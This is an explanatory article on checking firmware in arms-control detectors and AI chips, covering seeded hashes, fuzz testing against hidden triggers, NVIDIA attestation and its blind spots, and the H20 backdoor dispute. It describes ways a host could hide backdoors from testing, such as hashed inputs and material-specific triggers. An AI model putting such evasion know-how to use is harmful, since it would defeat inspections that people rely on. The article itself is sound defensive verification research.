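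Reading the chips at home could miss a specially made chip that returns the golden copy in a reader and something else in the device, perhaps by reacting to the order in which the processor requests addresses. The guidelines mention a similar danger, that a host could order two custom chips that look identical but work differently. To look for such chips, the team can cut open some of those it took home, which it could never do to the chip in use, and compare them under a microscope with chips of the same model from an independent supplier.

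### Which method to use

Geelhood and colleagues at PNNL recommend a seeded hash at the host's site. For chips that the inspector can take away, they prefer a bit-for-bit comparison because it checks every bit directly.

The hash tests the chip that will take the measurement, but it relies on a device that the host built. A private comparison of randomly selected chips uses the inspector's own equipment, but it tests other chips. To beat both methods, a host needs an altered chip that also gives the right hash, and the inspector must not draw an altered chip for comparison. If the states want only one method for the two-lamp device, random selection is better because it doesn't need a keypad or a screen.

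Neither method protects a device left alone with the host between visits. The team has to repeat the check before each series of measurements or fit the device with seals that show whether anyone has opened it. AI chips, which inspectors can't practically empty and read by hand, instead report hashes of their firmware in signed messages.

### A voting-machine check that reported a false match

American election officials already compare installed software with agreed hashes. In August 2020, Texas examined a voting system from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), a large American manufacturer. The examiner's report, *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (Mechler, 2020), describes a check that could report a match without comparing anything.

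The procedure used two USB drives, one holding the data exported from the voting machine and the other holding the checking scripts and a file of trusted hashes. The user started a separate computer from a DVD, and a script calculated the hashes of the exported data and compared them with the trusted ones. When Mechler forgot to copy the trusted hash file onto the drive, the computer displayed an error that there was no such file, and below it a message that the firmware matched the trusted hash file.

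The script compared files with diff, a standard program that prints the differences between two files and prints nothing if they are the same. It treated empty output as a match. But when a file is missing, diff also prints no differences, and it sends its error message through a separate channel that the script didn't check. The script could have checked the code that diff returns when it finishes, which is 0 for identical files, 1 for different files and 2 for an error. Mechler found the same mistake in the scripts for ES&S's other scanners and voting devices.

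He also found that the procedure for the central computers, which manage the election and add up the results, took its "golden" hashes from the computer itself, immediately after installation. Later checks could show that the software had not changed since then, but not that it was the version federal officials had approved. In an arms control inspection, this would be like letting the host install the program and then making the golden copy from the device.

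Nobody has shown that anyone exploited these flaws, and Appel and Greenhalgh write that they cannot know whether the bug was intentional. Mechler recommended approving the system anyway, with election offices running the check themselves and a second person watching. He learned during the examination that ES&S staff had been running it for some customers. The Texas Secretary of State (2022) described a check against hashes that the federal Election Assistance Commission had generated. But the vendor still supplies the instructions for calculating the machine's own hash, according to the Secretary of State's training slides in *Mastering Hash Validation*.

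Inspectors can guard against a mistake like ES&S's by testing the comparison program before they use it. They should run it once with the golden copy missing, once with a single byte changed and once with two identical files, and accept it only if it reports a failure in the first two runs and a match in the third. They should use their own program, which a treaty team can write in a few lines of code.

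False alarms are also a problem because a dishonest host could hide one deliberate change among thousands of harmless mismatches, as it could with builds that never quite match. Earlier in 2020, another Texas examiner, Sneeringer (2020), reported that about 7,000 files in an ES&S system appeared invalid because the company had missed an installation step that generates hashes. The two-lamp device has only one 8,192-byte chip to compare, so the team can investigate every mismatch before the measurement goes ahead.

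## Testing the finished device with unexpected inputs

A device may not behave as agreed even if its memory chip matches the golden copy. Vavrek and colleagues warn that hashing the source code can miss tampering with the equipment's firmware and hardware, as well as altered libraries and settings. The digitizer, which measures the electrical pulses from the detector, may run its own firmware, and the host may have altered a circuit. Testing the finished device covers all of these together, since tampering helps the host only if it changes the result.

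Treaty inspections have included very little testing of this kind. Under New START, inspectors mostly confirmed that a neutron counter responded to a calibration source. Vavrek and colleagues write that the inspectors did little or nothing to check the counter's software for tampering.

Fuzz testing gives the inspector a better chance of setting off a hidden switch by accident. A computer feeds a system many random inputs and checks for wrong behaviour. Software testers have used the method since the late 1980s, at first to find inputs that made programs crash.

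### The odds of hitting a trigger

Suppose the switch responds to a single pattern of b random bits. Each random test has a chance of 1/2^b of hitting it, so the chance that at least one of n tests does so is

1 − (1 − 1/2^b)^n ≈ n/2^b

If a single b-bit value triggers a backdoor, n random tests have about an n/2^b chance of hitting it, as long as n is much smaller than 2^b. A 32-bit trigger has about 4.3 billion possible values, so 10,000 tests have about a two in a million chance of hitting it.

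| Length of the trigger | 100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 32% | Practically certain |
| 16 bits | 0.15% | 14% |
| 24 bits | 6 in a million | 0.06% |
| 32 bits | 2 in 100 million | 2 in a million |

Each test of a radiation detector also takes time. At 30 seconds per test, 10,000 tests take three and a half days, and 4.3 billion would take about 4,000 years.

The host must be able to supply the trigger during a real inspection. In the two-lamp device, it might do this by hiding small radiation sources or bits of shielding near the object to change the spectrum. With 262,144 gamma rays in twelve energy bands, each band gets about 21,800, with a random scatter of about 150. The host can't set a band's count exactly, but it could reliably reach one of four levels 1,000 counts apart. Because the total is fixed, the host can choose levels for only eleven bands, which gives 22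 bits, or about 4.2 million patterns. Testing 10,000 random patterns would have only a 0.24 percent chance of including the right one.

Testing can work far better when testers see which parts of the program run. AFL++, a widely used fuzzing tool, keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and tries small changes to it. Newer versions split a four-byte comparison into four single-byte ones. In the ideal case, matching all four bytes then takes about 1,000 tries, roughly 256 for each byte, instead of billions.

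In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor detector on the fuzzer AFL++. They gave it ten eight-hour runs on each of 17 backdoors, seven authentic and ten synthetic. It found all 17, in an hour and a half on average, and a person had to check an average of seven suspicious behaviours. It can also work on machine code without the source by running the program in an emulator.

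An inspector could run AFL++ on the golden copy at home and use a separate χ² program to recognise wrong results. A host that expected this could have the program hash its input and compare the hash with a stored value. AFL++ could then no longer distinguish a nearly correct input from any other, and the odds would return to n/2^b. But a hash routine would be hard to explain in a 300-line program that has no other use for one.

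*Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes a project with the University of Wisconsin-Madison to apply this kind of guided testing to the executables of arms control equipment. The project's two papers so far report tests of a whole physical detector, where the inspector can't see which code runs.

### Comparing a detector with its own past

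Vavrek and colleagues call their method physical differential fuzz testing. They released it in 2024, and the journal *Science & Global Security* published it in December 2025. They assume that the inspector supplies the device, and the procedure has five steps:

1. The inspector measures a radioactive source many times, changes the device's settings at random each time, and stores the spectra as a baseline.
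2. The host takes the device away for certification and may tamper with it.
3. Both sides measure the warheads.
4. The host gives the device back.
5. The inspector repeats the tests with the same random settings and compares the new spectra with the baseline.

The inspector keeps the list of settings secret, for the same reason it hides the seed of a seeded hash. The host must have no chance to undo its changes between steps 3 and 4. Malicious code could also delete itself after falsifying a measurement, so Vavrek and colleagues suggest also running the tests before step 3, if the treaty allows it.

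The researchers compare each pair of spectra with a variant of the two-lamp device's formula,

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the two counts in channel j, and J is the number of channels, here 1,024. The formula divides by the sum of the counts because both spectra contain random scatter. A value near 1 means that the spectra differ about as much as chance predicts, and a much larger value suggests a real change.

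The detector was a four-inch cube of sodium iodide crystal with a tube that turned the crystal's flashes of light into electrical pulses. A commercial digitizer sent the data to a small Linux computer. Lead bricks partly enclosed the crystal and a weak caesium-137 source.

### Two kinds of tampering

Vavrek and colleagues attacked their own device in two ways. Both attacks replaced functions in numpy, a Python library that the measuring software uses, while the program was running. The measuring software's source code did not change, so its hash would still have matched.

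In the first attack, a clock triggered the malicious code between 2 and 3 p.m. on a Friday. The code duplicated 10 percent of the gamma rays at random, so that a warhead missing about a tenth of its material would look complete. The second attack counted the gamma rays in each measurement, compared the total with an expected total, and dropped or duplicated gamma rays to make the two match.

For each attack, the researchers took 100 measurements of 30 seconds, first on the clean device and then on the altered one. One sequence therefore takes 50 minutes of measuring.

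| | Clock attack | Count attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests varied | Pulse width, gain (amplification) and the computer's clock | Pulse width and gain |
| Alarm threshold for χ²/ν | 2 | 4 |
| Result on the clean device | No alarms | Nearly all values below the threshold, with one false alarm at the first measurement |
| Result on the altered device | 38 alarms in 100 | 70 alarms in 100 |

The tests detected both attacks because no material was missing from the caesium source. The malicious code still corrected for missing material, which distorted the spectrum. In the count attack, the random settings alone changed the total count, and the code adjusted for that change too. In one test it removed more than half of the counts.

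The clock tests drew times between 1 and 4 p.m., so about a third of them fell within the attack window. That share seems generous, since the researchers knew the window. If an inspector knew only that the trigger was some hour of the week, 100 tests would miss it 55 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of catching it would require about 500 tests, which would take a little over four hours. But a clock trigger helps the host only if it is active during the real inspection, and the inspector knows roughly when that will be, so it makes sense to draw most of the test times from the planned schedule.

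The thresholds are a weaker point. The researchers raised theirs from 2 to 4 for the second attack, probably because the detector's response had drifted more between the two sequences, and they call such adjustments "somewhat ad-hoc". A treaty would have to fix the threshold beforehand. More tests also mean more false alarms. If chance alone pushes one comparison in a thousand over the threshold, a run of 100 comparisons has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and a run of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance.

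### A trigger that reacts only to plutonium

Neither experiment included the attack that should worry an inspector most, in which malicious code analyses the spectrum and acts only when it recognises weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. No number of tests with caesium would trigger such code. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is possible, and compare it to the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

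One suggestion is to test with standard uranium and plutonium sources, though these are harder to transport and handle than a small caesium source. Even they might not be enough, because a host could make the backdoor's trigger react only to the spectrum of a whole warhead, and the inspector can't own a copy of the warhead.

The inspector could also check for a longer running time or a heavier load on the processor, which might reveal a backdoor that duplicates gamma rays. Gamma rays arrive at random intervals that follow a known distribution, so the backdoor has to give each duplicate an arrival time that fits, and adjusting all the times takes extra computing. Dropping gamma rays at random needs no such adjustment, so this check would miss an attack that only removes counts.

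A more ordinary problem is that temperature changes the amplification in the detector's tube, which stretches or squeezes the whole spectrum. The researchers took both sequences in the same place within a few hours, whereas a device in a real inspection might be away for weeks. Electronics that correct for the drift would give the host one more component to tamper with, so Vavrek and colleagues suggest a detector material less sensitive to temperature, such as cadmium zinc telluride.

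### A trusted twin

Once a device has been in the host's hands, the inspector can't add to its baseline. If somebody thinks of a new kind of trigger a year later, there is no trustworthy record to compare with. Detectors that went into use before anyone thought of fuzz testing have no baseline at all. Li and colleagues therefore compared the suspect detector with a trusted twin in the inspector's laboratory. Both get the same random settings, and the inspector can generate new ones at any time.

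Detectors of the same type can differ. The team used three sodium iodide detectors of the same size, two made by Harshaw and one by Bicron, and one of them dated from 1985 or earlier. The detectors blurred the caesium peak by 3.42 to 4.33 percent of its energy, and each needed a different voltage, between 800 and 1,000 volts. To make the spectra comparable, the team measured a europium source with each detector, matched five to seven peaks to their known energies, and converted every spectrum to a common energy scale.

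Li and colleagues then ran 100 measurements of 30 seconds each per detector, with and without a clock attack. This time the malicious code worked only on Sundays and counted half of the gamma rays twice. They write that a host could use it to keep half of the radioactive material, but 50 percent more counts make up for the removal of only a third.

Pairs of untampered spectra from the same detector gave a χ²/ν of about 0.6, and a fixed threshold cleanly separated the attacked measurements. Most untampered pairs from different detectors gave values from about 3 to 15, so the first paper's thresholds would have raised a false alarm in almost every such comparison.

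The attack was still visible, but only when the measurements were plotted against pulse width. The unattacked points then formed a curve, and the attacked points lay a roughly constant distance above it. The attacked points were hard to pick out in plots against gain or measurement order. The pulse-width plot revealed the attack across manufacturers, regardless of whether the twin had the sharper or the blurrier spectrum.

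This is encouraging but fairly preliminary. The team judged the plots by eye, with the attacked points already coloured orange, and the paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates. The curve also has a different shape for each pair of detectors, so an inspector would have to learn it from honest measurements of the same pair, and those may not exist. The attack was also large. If two detectors were otherwise identical, duplicating 10 percent of the gamma rays instead of 50 would raise χ²/ν only about 1/21 as much, an increase that could easily be hidden by the differences between real detectors. Li and colleagues leave smaller attacks, and detectors with ordinary damage, to future work.

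The first measurement of a sequence sometimes gave a value as high as that of an attacked measurement, apparently because the device had just started up. If inspectors discarded the first measurement, a host that knew they did so could have its switch work only on the first measurement after the power comes on. Restarting the device several times during the tests would be better, since the normal start-up effect appears only occasionally.

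Like a golden copy, a twin doesn't help if it contains the same switch, which can happen if the host builds both devices. The inspector could instead build the twin at home from the agreed design and the golden copy, or pick one at random from the host's batch and take it apart after the tests.

### When the device shows only a lamp

These experiments compared whole spectra, which an information barrier hides. Vavrek and colleagues expect fuzz testing to be less useful with such barriers, because the barriers usually reduce a measurement to between one and six bits. Many warhead detectors also have few settings to vary, as a security measure. This also gives the host fewer ways to supply a trigger, for example when a device has one button and no clock.

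The inspector can learn more from a single lamp by testing sources close to the limit. If an unaltered device shows green half the time for a source, 100 tests should give 50 green results, give or take 10, so a device that gives 80 has changed. With a source far above the limit, the same change might not affect the lamp.

At home, the inspector's team can test copies without the barrier. It can also run different tests on several copies in parallel, so ten copies would complete in one day the tests that take a single device ten days.

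Designers can reduce the amount of testing needed by using less digital electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a detector circuit made from common transistors and resistors. The pulses, which may contain secret information, pass through an amplifier of only 15 components, which an inspector can list and examine one by one. A circuit this small has little room for a switch triggered by a 32-bit pattern. But the study does not cover the detector itself, the high-voltage supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron generator, and a host could tamper with any of those.

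## How an AI chip reports its firmware

Two states might agree to limit large AI training runs, or to keep advanced chips out of certain places. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of chips, too many for inspectors to open one by one, so checking compliance would be much easier if the chips reported on themselves.

For a location report, a server in a known place could send the chip a random number and time how long the chip takes to sign it and send it back. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A use report might give the hours a chip has worked, or the number of other chips it has exchanged data with. The chip's firmware would produce both reports, so a host that could install its own firmware could make the chip sign anything. An inspector therefore has to know which firmware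 a chip is running before relying on anything else it reports. Some AI chips already provide this information through attestation, a signed report of the hashes of the firmware they have loaded.

The best-documented case is NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. It built attestation for customers who rent chips in somebody else's data centre and want evidence that the operator hasn't tampered with anything before they send private data. NVIDIA calls the arrangement confidential computing, and introduced it with the Hopper generation (the H100 and related chips). Support continued with Blackwell (the B200 and B300), and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the newer Vera Rubin systems.

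NVIDIA has published overviews of the system but no full specification. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together how it works from patents, a white paper, a conference talk, a forum post and the public parts of NVIDIA's software. They then ran experiments on H100 chips.

### Fixed code at power-on

The chip contains several small processors that start, manage or protect the rest of the chip and do no AI calculations. The first to run is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts as soon as the chip has power, independently of the computer's main processor, and runs code from read-only memory inside the chip. Nobody can change this code after manufacture, and no earlier code in the chip can check it, so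 it is the chip's root of trust. Some boards also carry a separate security chip from another company, Microchip. On these boards, both that chip and the read-only code check the FSP's firmware before it runs.

The rest of the start-up depends on the driver, the software through which the computer's operating system controls the AI chip. On Hopper and Blackwell it goes roughly like this:

1. The driver puts two firmware files, which come with it, into the computer's memory.
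2. It tells the FSP where the first file is and sends the file's hash, a signature, and the public key for checking the signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the first file.
4. The code in the first file checks the second file and starts it on another small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip from then on.

The driver supplies the public key in step 2, so the check is useful only if the FSP can distinguish NVIDIA's key from any other. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a malicious file and send a matching key. The chip presumably holds a fixed fingerprint of the right key, as many chips do. Both sources call the first file FMC, but Gu and colleagues expand this to "First Mutable Code" and the Linux kernel documentation to "Falcon Microcontroller".

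In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write that the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that the hardware blocks any change to loaded firmware until the next reset. This would stop a host from installing its own firmware, but not an old NVIDIA release with a known flaw, because the signature on that release is still valid. To rule that out, an inspector needs to know which release the chip has loaded.

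### Sixty-four records and two keys

The chip's report contains 64 records. Each has a type, a size and the hash of one component, such as a firmware file or a group of settings.

The chip signs the report with a private key. NVIDIA states that it fuses a private key into each chip at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the computer. According to a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, the chip signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at start-up from a fused secret and the hashes of certain firmware. The fused private key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

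The chip derives its attestation key from a hash of its early firmware, which ties the report's signature to that firmware. Changing even one bit of the early firmware would change the hash and therefore the key. Modified early firmware that got past the firmware signature check through some flaw would therefore not have the key that genuine firmware uses. The verifier (the program that checks the report) also compares a firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report.

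### Checking a report

The verifier first sends the chip a fresh random number, usually called a nonce, which the chip must include in its signed report. Without the nonce, a host could save a good report, replace the firmware, and send the old report at every later check. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything in a verification result, includes an entry for whether the nonce in the report matches the one the verifier sent.

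The verifier then needs to know that the signing key belongs to a real NVIDIA chip. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular owner, and here five of them form a chain:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip | Carries the public key that checks the report |
| Device identity | The chip | Identifies this one chip |
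| Provisioner | The driver | Belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the chip's identity |
| Model | The driver | Sits between the provisioner and the root |
| Root | The driver, but the verifier uses its own copy | Signs itself, so the verifier has to trust it from the start |

The verifier replaces the chain's root certificate with its own copy because a corrupted driver could otherwise supply an entirely false chain, including the root. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It requests the report and checks the signature only if the chain passes.

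A valid signature shows that a genuine chip produced these 64 records, but not that the hashes in them are correct. To check the hashes, the verifier reads the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS (the start-up firmware stored on the chip's board) from the report. It downloads NVIDIA's file of reference values for each, checks the signatures on those files, and compares every record with the allowed values. If any record doesn't match, the chip fails the check.

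The verifier uses the version numbers in the report to choose which reference values to download. It therefore compares an old but genuine release with that release's own values and finds a match, unless NVIDIA has withdrawn them. A pass means that the chip has loaded some release that NVIDIA published, so an inspector who wants a particular release also has to compare the version numbers with the agreed ones.

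Intel (2026) gives a sample result for two Blackwell chips with driver version 590.48.01 and VBIOS version 97.00.D9.00.35. Secure boot is on, the debugging functions are disabled, and the hashes match. The certificates for the chip's own signature expire in 9999, but those for the two files of reference values expire in October and December 2027. A treaty that relied on these files would need NVIDIA to keep renewing its signatures.

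The sample also passes a check that the chip is a supported type, although NVIDIA describes that check as testing for Ampere or Hopper, two older generations. The description is probably out of date, but an inspector who relied on the check would want to read the code that performs it.

### Where the reference values come from

NVIDIA distributes its reference values from a public server, in files called Reference Integrity Manifests. The IETF, which develops internet standards, describes the server on its wiki. One request returns a list of identifiers, each naming a product and a firmware release, and a second request with one of those identifiers returns the signed file.

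The worked example there is a network card. Its file contains a configuration version and four SHA-512 hashes. NVIDIA's certificate for the signing key is valid from 2025 to 2039 and names NVIDIA as both issuer and owner.

Anybody can query the server, so an inspector could save the file for each release as it appears and later check whether the server returns different values for the same release. But this only detects changes. An inspector can't recalculate the values from the firmware's source code, because NVIDIA doesn't publish it.

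It isn't clear that an outsider can recalculate the measurements, even from the firmware files. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user asked whether anyone could reproduce the values without querying a chip. The only reply explained what the chip measures but didn't answer that question.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper chips by blowing fuses that permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. The chip includes these fuses in its measurements, so the repair changed the hashes, and repaired chips failed attestation with drivers older than version 550.127.05, which did not recognise the new values. NVIDIA said that these failures were not a security vulnerability. This is almost certainly true, but an inspector faced with a failed chip would have only the manufacturer's statement to rely on.

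### What the report leaves out

The user in that forum thread had run into the most important gap. He had compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver for unrelated reasons, and the chip still passed attestation, even though one of the two sets of reference values is called the "driver" set. According to the reply, that set covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver itself.

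| Part of the system | Does the AI chip's report cover it? |
|---|---|
| VBIOS | Yes |
| Fuses, which hold permanent settings | Yes |
| Firmware that the driver loads onto the chip | Yes |
| The driver in the computer's kernel | No |
| The program and AI model that the customer runs | No |
| The software that sets up connections between chips | No |
| The chip's location | No |

For a use report, the rows the chip doesn't cover matter more than the ones it does, because genuine firmware will run a forbidden training job just as it would a permitted one.

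The computer's main processor can fill some of these gaps. Recent Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the operator cannot read or alter, and can sign a report of the software that the virtual machine started with. The report covers the driver if the driver was part of that software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer verifies this report together with the AI chip's. Intel calls attestation of the AI chip alone incomplete and recommends attesting both.

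This works well for a cloud customer, who builds the virtual machine and so knows what its hash should be. In an inspection, the host would normally build it, so the two states would have to agree on its contents and the inspector would have to rebuild it from source, as with the lamp program. But the virtual machine contains an operating system, and NVIDIA keeps part of the software that AI programs depend on closed, so even after an exact rebuild the inspector would not know what much of the code does.

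Large AI jobs use many chips at once, and support for confidential computing across several chips is still growing. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported only one Blackwell chip per confidential virtual machine (NVIDIA, 2025). Its B200 and B300 systems now support up to eight, with encrypted links between them. On the B300, however, the operator of the computer runs the software that controls those links. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer cannot yet get evidence of which version of this software is running, how the operator has configured it, or how the switches route data between chips. Verifying an agreement that limits how many chips may work together would require that information.

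Larger systems produce more reports because each part signs its own. According to NVIDIA, the parts of its rack-sized systems store their keys in several kinds of security chip, and the certificates for all these keys trace back to an NVIDIA certificate authority.

In confidential mode, the driver also accepts no work until somebody has marked the chip as ready. But NVIDIA notes that users can set this mark by hand, and the chip doesn't measure the driver that enforces it, so an inspector should rely on the report instead. The report describes the chip only since its last reset, so the inspector would have to request new ones often. A host can also ignore these requests or keep some chips switched off and undeclared, and attestation can't reveal a chip that never reports.

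### What the 2025 study could not determine

Gu and colleagues had eight H100 chips and full control of the computer that housed them. They added logging to NVIDIA's public drivers and watched the messages between the computer and the chip. They could not look inside the chip or read its firmware, and several basic questions remained unanswered.

Public sources disagree about which processor produces the attestation report. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA's engineers said it was the FSP, but the company's patents describe another security processor, SEC2, doing it. According to the forum user's reading of the public code, the driver requests the signed hashes from the GSP. These accounts could all be partly right if one processor signs the report and another passes it on. Gu and colleagues argue that the question makes no difference to security, because the FSP and SEC2 are both inside the trusted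 boundary. That's reasonable for a customer who trusts NVIDIA, but an inspector who wants to review the code that does the measuring has to know which processor runs it.

They could not see how the GSP and SEC2 start each other either, because the handoff happens inside the chip. They infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell chips. The Linux kernel documentation describes a start-up for Hopper and Blackwell that does not involve SEC2. Different Blackwell products may start differently. The study tested no Blackwell chips, so its conclusions about them come only from reading code.

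One experiment concerned the chip's control registers, the memory cells through which a computer reads and changes the chip's settings. In confidential mode, a firewall is supposed to hide most of these registers from the computer's operator. The team wrote a program that read the whole 16-megabyte range four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
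|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall clearly works, but 1,042 locations still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do, so the team could not tell whether any of these locations is dangerous and asked the company to explain them.

The team also found that some traffic between the driver and the chip, including command headers, stays readable, and that an operator might be able to reorder or repeat commands. They reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA. The weaknesses matter more to a customer with secrets than to an inspector who only wants to know the firmware version. NVIDIA's protections also do not cover an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes inside, as a state with custody of the chip might try to do.

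### Beside the seeded hash

Attestation and the seeded hash of an inspection device both start with a number that the host can't predict. In PNNL's tool, that number is a seed that changes the hash itself. An NVIDIA chip's hashes have to match published values, so they are the same whatever number the verifier sends, and the chip adds the number only when it signs. This shows that the signature is new, but a corrupted measuring routine could just as easily sign a stored set of correct hashes.

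Appel and Greenhalgh's objection to hash checks on voting machines therefore also applies here. NVIDIA's defence is that code nobody can change runs first at start-up, and each stage checks the next before handing over to it. This argument is sound if the first stages do what NVIDIA says they do, but an outsider has no practical way to check that.

A hidden second processor could answer a seeded hash, but it couldn't forge an NVIDIA chip's signature without the chip's private key. Because every chip has its own key, an inspector could also use the reports to count chips. However, the host could still pass the inspector's number to a genuine chip in another country and return that chip's report. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's mechanism provides no information about where a machine physically is.

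The deeper difference is who supplies the parts of the check:

| | Seeded hash in the two-lamp device | Attestation in an NVIDIA chip |
|---|---|---|
| Code that measures the firmware | The host writes it, and the inspector reviews and rebuilds it | NVIDIA writes it and keeps the source closed |
| Secret behind the answer | None | A private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip |
| Expected result | The inspector calculates it from the golden copy | NVIDIA publishes it |
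| Comparison | The inspector's team | NVIDIA's server, or a verifier that the inspector runs |

An inspector can take over only the task in the last row. NVIDIA has published its verifier's source code, and a state could write its own verifier. But NVIDIA also runs the services that supply the reference values and certificate status. Intel's verification service can check NVIDIA chips locally, without sending the report to NVIDIA, though Intel writes that it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

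A match in the two-lamp device connects the chip to source code that the inspector has read. With an NVIDIA chip, the inspector can only match the firmware to a file that NVIDIA released, compiled from source the inspector has never seen with a toolchain the inspector can't test. If NVIDIA put a hidden switch in an official release, every chip with that release would pass. A cloud customer has already decided to trust NVIDIA, so it is reasonable for them to stop at this check. Two states might not share that trust, and whether an open design could replace it is as much a political dispute as a technical one.

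## Checking AI chip firmware when the manufacturer is not trusted

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20 chip and submit supporting documents. The H20 is a slowed-down Hopper chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had called NVIDIA's location and remote-shutdown technology mature. The regulator published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied having any backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* and argued that any built-in remote control would give hackers and hostile states a way in.

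China was in much the same position as an inspector, except that the chips were in its own data centres, so its engineers could open, test and destroy as many as they liked. But only NVIDIA had the source code, the toolchain and the signing keys. An inspector under an AI agreement could easily be worse off than China, because the host would keep the chips and a company in the host's country might have designed them.

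### Five checks on a closed chip

A source review needs the manufacturer's consent, and states have sometimes obtained it. From 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearances examined the source code of its equipment for British networks. In 2018, the centre's oversight board, chaired by a senior British cyber security official, reported that it could give only limited assurance. One reason was that Huawei's builds were not repeatable, so the staff could not confirm that the equipment ran the code they had read.

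Any source review of NVIDIA's firmware would therefore have to include a rebuild. NVIDIA could allow this under a confidentiality agreement, but the visiting team would need to run the build on its own computer.

Rebuilding the firmware from source does not check the compiler, and diverse double-compiling, which does, also needs the compiler's source. This might be feasible for some NVIDIA firmware, because NVIDIA has said that it writes part of its security firmware in SPARK, a language designed for formal proof. The usual SPARK compiler belongs to the GCC family, whose source is public. The method would work only if NVIDIA used a published version of that compiler and recorded the build exactly.

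Without source code, the team can read the machine code. NVIDIA distributes the GSP's firmware with its driver, in a file of tens of megabytes. AI models missed most of Grabowski and colleagues' backdoors in files of about that size, though China could also assign many skilled people to read the code. The team still couldn't run an altered copy on the chip to see what a suspicious function does, because the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

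A team can read out all the installed code that is stored outside the chip's package. It can copy the driver's files and read the VBIOS from the memory chip on the board, then compare copies from hundreds of cards bought through different sellers. This would expose a special version installed in a few cards, but not one installed in every card. Anonymous purchase, which the PNNL guidelines suggest for compilers, doesn't help much with the H20, because NVIDIA made that chip for one country and could have put the same backdoor in every one without affecting customers elsewhere.

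The read-only code inside the chip is much harder to get. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it under an electron microscope, but an H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. Even good images may not reveal tampering. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could weaken a processor's random number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, leaving the visible wiring as designed. A year later, another group found a way to see such changes.

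Testing is unlikely to find a well-designed remote shutdown in a chip. Its builder would want to stop others from using it, and so would probably make it respond only to a command with a valid digital signature, which no feasible number of random tests would produce.

The team can instead check the route a command would take. An H20 has no internet connection of its own, so a remote command would have to come through the server. Engineers can record the server's traffic or disconnect the server from the network. Running some chips offline for a year would also reveal a hidden switch that stops a chip unless it regularly receives a new signed licence, a mechanism James Petrie proposed for AI chips in 2024. The test would not reveal a switch that waits for a command or for a date three years away.

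### What could have settled the H20 claim

If the accusation was true, China could have proved it by publishing the location of the code and an input that triggers it, which any H20 owner could then have tested. Nobody has published such evidence. A state might keep such a discovery secret, but China had already accused NVIDIA in public and would have gained a great deal by showing that it was right. It also had a reason to make the accusation without evidence, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. I think the regulator's statement was most likely just an inference from what Americans said NVIDIA could build.

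NVIDIA had a harder task because it had to show that something was absent. Its attestation reports would not have helped, since NVIDIA supplies the keys, the measuring code and the reference values. Its best offer would have been a source review, a rebuild on Chinese computers, and a comparison of the result with firmware from cards China had picked at random. That would have covered the firmware NVIDIA can update, but not the read-only code or the circuits.

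A state that is first to discover an ordinary security flaw can use it like a backdoor. NVIDIA regularly publishes fixes for flaws in its drivers and firmware. Reber's denial could therefore be sincere even if an intelligence agency had a way in.

### The Chip Security Act

The lawmakers' proposal that the regulator cited was probably the Chip Security Act, which members of both major US parties introduced in May 2025. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users.

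Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to do this under the draft: inspecting facilities, collecting statements from companies ("attestations" in the ordinary sense), or having the chips answer location signals, which is the only method that depends on the chip.

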